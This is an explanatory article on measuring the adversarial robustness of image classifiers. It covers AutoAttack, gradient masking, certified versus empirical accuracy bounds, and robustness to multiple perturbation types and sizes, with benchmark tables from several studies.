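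Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified a fixed step size as one of two common reasons why this search fails. With most fixed sizes, the loss soon stops rising, so a test with many steps isn't necessarily thorough. Their version starts with large steps and halves the step size when progress slows, each time returning to the best point found so far.

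The other reason is the loss itself. If a classifier gives the correct label a probability very close to 1, the gradient can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero. This happened with a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. Dividing the model's output scores by a constant made the same search far more effective, even though it changed none of the model's answers. Croce and Hein therefore designed a loss that such rescaling doesn't affect. Their search lowered the model's accuracy from 81.30% to only 79.67% with the ordinary loss, but to 41.16% with the new one. This problem is an example of gradient masking, in which small harmful changes exist but the gradient doesn't lead to them.

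### Upper and lower limits

A successful search proves that the classifier fails on an image, but an unsuccessful one proves nothing, because a better search might succeed. Adversarial accuracy is therefore only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. Certification provides a lower limit. It is a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the size limit can make the classifier wrong on a given image. An image without a proof may still be safe, since the proof methods rely on approximations. The three scores therefore always fall in this order:

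certified accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ adversarial accuracy.

For one MNIST network in Croce and Hein's tests, the lower and upper limits on robust accuracy almost meet. Its developers had proved that 93.32% of test digits would stay correctly classified when each pixel could change by up to 0.3, and their own attacks had left 96.38% correctly classified. Croce and Hein's attacks lowered the upper limit to 93.96%. That leaves about 64 of the 10,000 test digits undecided, down from about 306.

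Most models have no such proof, so a tester knows only an upper limit on their worst-case accuracy. When two models are compared by these limits, one may score higher only because its worst perturbations are harder to find. A tester can be certain which model is more robust only if one model's certified accuracy is higher than the other's adversarial accuracy.

### Keeping the worst result over several attacks

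Since any single search can fail, Croce and Hein combined four into a standard test called AutoAttack. Two are gradient searches with different losses. The third looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, and the fourth tries random square patches, using only the classifier's outputs, not its gradient. The classifier fails on an image if any of the four searches succeeds.

The table shows the results for four CIFAR-10 defences, named after their developers, in percent. All were published between 2018 and 2020.

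| Defence | Clean | Gradient, ordinary loss | Gradient, new loss | Smallest change | Square patches | All four combined | Developers' figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.80 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 | 58.6 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
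| Pang and colleagues | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |

Under AutoAttack, the accuracy of Wang and Zhang's defence fell from a reported 58.6% to 29.35%. By its developers' figures, the defence was more than 11 points better than the older one by Madry and colleagues, but under AutoAttack it is almost 15 points worse. The strongest single attack in AutoAttack left accuracy at 31.19%, so nearly 2% of the images withstood that attack but failed under another.

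No single attack worked best against all four defences. Against Xiao and colleagues' defence, the search for the smallest change found nothing, while the square patches, the weakest attack on two of the other defences, reduced accuracy to 20.44%.

Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models with AutoAttack. For 48 of them, it gave a lower score than the developers had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than 10 points. For the remaining model, the developers had used 180 restarts and reported a score 0.03 points lower than AutoAttack's.

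Some defences add randomness to the classifier, so its answer to the same image can vary and a single failed attack is even weaker evidence of robustness. Croce and Hein attacked these defences by averaging the gradient over 20 computations before each step. In nine such tests, they found accuracy 6 to 38 percentage points lower than reported.

Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimum test, not the strongest possible one. It has since become the basis of RobustBench, the main public leaderboard. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ran it on 30 robust models, many of them from RobustBench. The best CIFAR-10 score at the usual ℓ∞ limit was 67.8%, shared by two models, and the best ImageNet score was 53.9%. Six years earlier, Croce and Hein's highest scores at the same limits were 59.53% for CIFAR-10 and 27.6% for the only ImageNet model they tested at that limit.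 The 2026 figures have a margin of error of about three points because they come from 1,000 images per dataset. The full leaderboard may also include higher scores, since the 2026 study tested only a selection of models.

### Several types of perturbation at once

A model can resist one type of perturbation and fail on another. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), Tramèr and Boneh compare two ways of measuring robustness to several types. The lenient metric is the average of the model's adversarial accuracy over the types. Under the strict metric, the attacker picks the worst type for each image, so an image counts only if the model classifies it correctly under every type of attack.

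They trained CIFAR-10 models on ℓ∞ noise of up to 4/255, on rotations and shifts, or on both. When training on both, they used either all the harmful examples for each image or only the worst one. The table gives percent accuracy on 1,000 images.

| Trained on | ℓ∞ noise | Rotations and shifts | Average | Worst type for each image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ noise only | 71.0 | 8.9 | 40.0 | 8.7 |
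| Rotations and shifts only | 0.0 | 82.5 | 41.3 | 0.0 |
| Both, all examples | 67.8 | 78.2 | 73.0 | 65.2 |
| Both, worst example | 69.6 | 75.2 | 72.4 | 65.7 |

One of the two specialised models fails on nine images in ten and the other on every image, though a 40% average would suggest that both are moderately robust. Training on both types helps greatly under either metric. The two versions of this training differ by less than a point, too little to rank them.

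On MNIST, the choice of metric changes the ranking of models. Models trained separately on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 noise average 38.2%, 43.0% and 46.7% over the three types. On the strict metric they score 6.8%, 0.0% and 0.4%, so the ℓ∞ model, which has the lowest average, ranks first.

As with random variants, the gap between the two scores depends on whether the same images fail each time. Tramèr and Boneh's best CIFAR-10 model for ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise withstood ℓ∞ noise on 65.7% of images, ℓ1 noise on 62.5%, and both on 61.1%. If the failures had been unrelated, it would have withstood both on only 41%. The model therefore failed on mostly the same images under both types of noise.

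Even so, training on several types involves a trade-off. The best specialised models in the table reach 71.0% and 82.5%, so a single model that matched both could score up to 71.0% on the strict metric, but the best one scores 65.7%. Tramèr and Boneh prove that for some data this trade-off is unavoidable. In their example, each input has one strong feature, which usually matches the label, and many weak ones that are each only slightly correlated with it. An ℓ∞ perturbation can change every number slightly, which is enough to reverse all the weak features but not the strong one. An ℓ1 perturbation can change a single number a lot, which can reverse the strong feature but hardly affects the sum of the weak ones. Whichever features a classifier uses, its average error over the two types is at least 50%, no better than always giving the same answer.

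The strict score can still overstate robustness if an attacker mixes perturbation types within one image. Tramèr and Boneh let an attacker use part of its allowance for rotation and shift and the rest for ℓ∞ noise. The best model's accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Mixing ℓ∞ with ℓ1 noise lowered accuracy by only three points on CIFAR-10.

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to 16 CIFAR-10 models and nine types of attack, including colour shifts and elastic distortions, at 20 strengths each. It scores a model on each of the 180 attacks by dividing the model's accuracy by that of a reference network trained against that attack, then multiplying by 100. The highest average score was 67.76, but no model scored above 3.30 on its worst attack.

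Both numbers are percentages of the reference network's accuracy, not of the images. Their worst case is also a worst column, the one attack that most lowers the model's accuracy across all the images. Since the reference network's accuracy can't exceed 100%, a score of 3.30 means the model got at most 3.3% of the images right under that attack. The share it gets right under all 180 attacks can only be the same or lower. One very strong setting among the 180 is enough to determine the score, so how worrying the result is depends on which attacks were chosen.

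The two scores also support different conclusions about training. The three models with the best worst-attack scores ranked fourth to sixth by average score. In separate experiments, training for longer raised the average score but lowered the worst-attack score, and elastic distortions accounted for the entire drop. Extra training images raised the average score and left the worst-attack score about the same.

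Results from Scionis and colleagues show the same problem in newer models. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy, in percent, for five of their CIFAR-10 models. The average is over the three columns before it.

| Trained against | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 12 | Average | Worst type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ (one of the two top scorers) | 67.8 | 70.9 | 10.3 | 49.7 | 10.3 |
| ℓ∞ (ResNet-18) | 57.6 | 65.7 | 5.3 | 42.9 | 5.3 |
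| ℓ2 (ResNet-18) | 44.1 | 77.1 | 43.1 | 54.8 | 43.1 |
| ℓ1 | 35.5 | 62.2 | 52.0 | 49.9 | 35.5 |
| All three | 35.5 | 58.9 | 41.3 | 45.2 | 35.5 |

The top scorer under ℓ∞ and the model trained against ℓ1 have nearly the same average, but their accuracies under the worst type are 10.3% and 35.5%. The ResNet-18 trained against ℓ2 beats the model trained against all three types in every column, so training on more types doesn't guarantee the best combined result. These figures don't include the strict per-image score, which can't be higher than the last column. If failures overlap as much as they did for Tramèr and Boneh's models, the strict score is probably only slightly lower.

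### Accuracy at every perturbation size

A score at one size limit doesn't show what happens at other sizes. A curve does: it starts at clean accuracy for size zero and can only fall as the limit grows. Instead of repeating an attack at many limits, a tester can search for the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier fail on each image. If dᵢ is the size found for image i, and zero when the classifier is already wrong, then

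accuracy at size ε = share of images with dᵢ > ε.

One search per image therefore gives the entire curve. Scionis and colleagues run several such searches and keep the smallest dᵢ found for each image. The true minimum may be smaller, so the curve is an upper limit on the true curve at every size, and further searching can only lower it.

They chose the mix of searches on 17 models and tested it on the other 13, allowing 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes through the network per image. At the usual ℓ2 limits, their mix was at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 models and lowered accuracy by another 1.5 points on average. One ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 20.3% under AutoAttack to 15.5%, so a standard AutoAttack score can be several points too high. At the usual ℓ∞ limits, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average.

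Over whole curves, the new mix did better than AutoAttack on most models under every measure of size compared. However, the comparison favours the mix because it scores attacks by how close they come to the best result from the same pool of searches that the mix is drawn from. The pool also contains only gradient-based searches, so it could overrate a defence that masks its gradients. In Croce and Hein's MNIST tests, the square patches, which need no gradient, were the strongest attack or tied for strongest on every model.

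Some curves cross. Under ℓ∞, one ImageNet model leads another by almost nine points at the usual limit but falls behind at larger sizes. When Scionis and colleagues ranked the 20 CIFAR-10 models at different ℓ2 sizes, 17 of them moved by at least five places. Part of this reordering is inevitable, because the ranking near size zero is by clean accuracy, which adversarial training tends to lower.

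To avoid choosing one perturbation size, they rank models by the area under the curve, divided by the area for an imaginary model that is as robust on each image as the best model in the pool for that image. This can change which model ranks first. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, the model with the largest area was 1.3 points behind the two leaders at the usual limit.

But this ranking is lenient because the area under the curve equals the average of the dᵢ, so a few very robust images can make up for many fragile ones. Suppose one model fails at size 0.1 on one image and 1.9 on another, and a second model fails at 0.9 on both. The first model has the larger average, 1.0 against 0.9, but at a limit of 0.5 it gets only one image right, while the second gets both. The area also includes robustness at sizes that may never occur in use. Scionis and colleagues advise looking at the curve itself, at the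 sizes that matter for the application.

The curves can also save work when a tester compares a new model with an established one. If the new model's curve after 4,000 passes is below the established model's curve after 12,000, the tester can stop, because more searching can only lower the new model's curve. The established model does better in the 12,000-pass test, but this doesn't prove it is more robust, because a stronger attack could still lower its curve.
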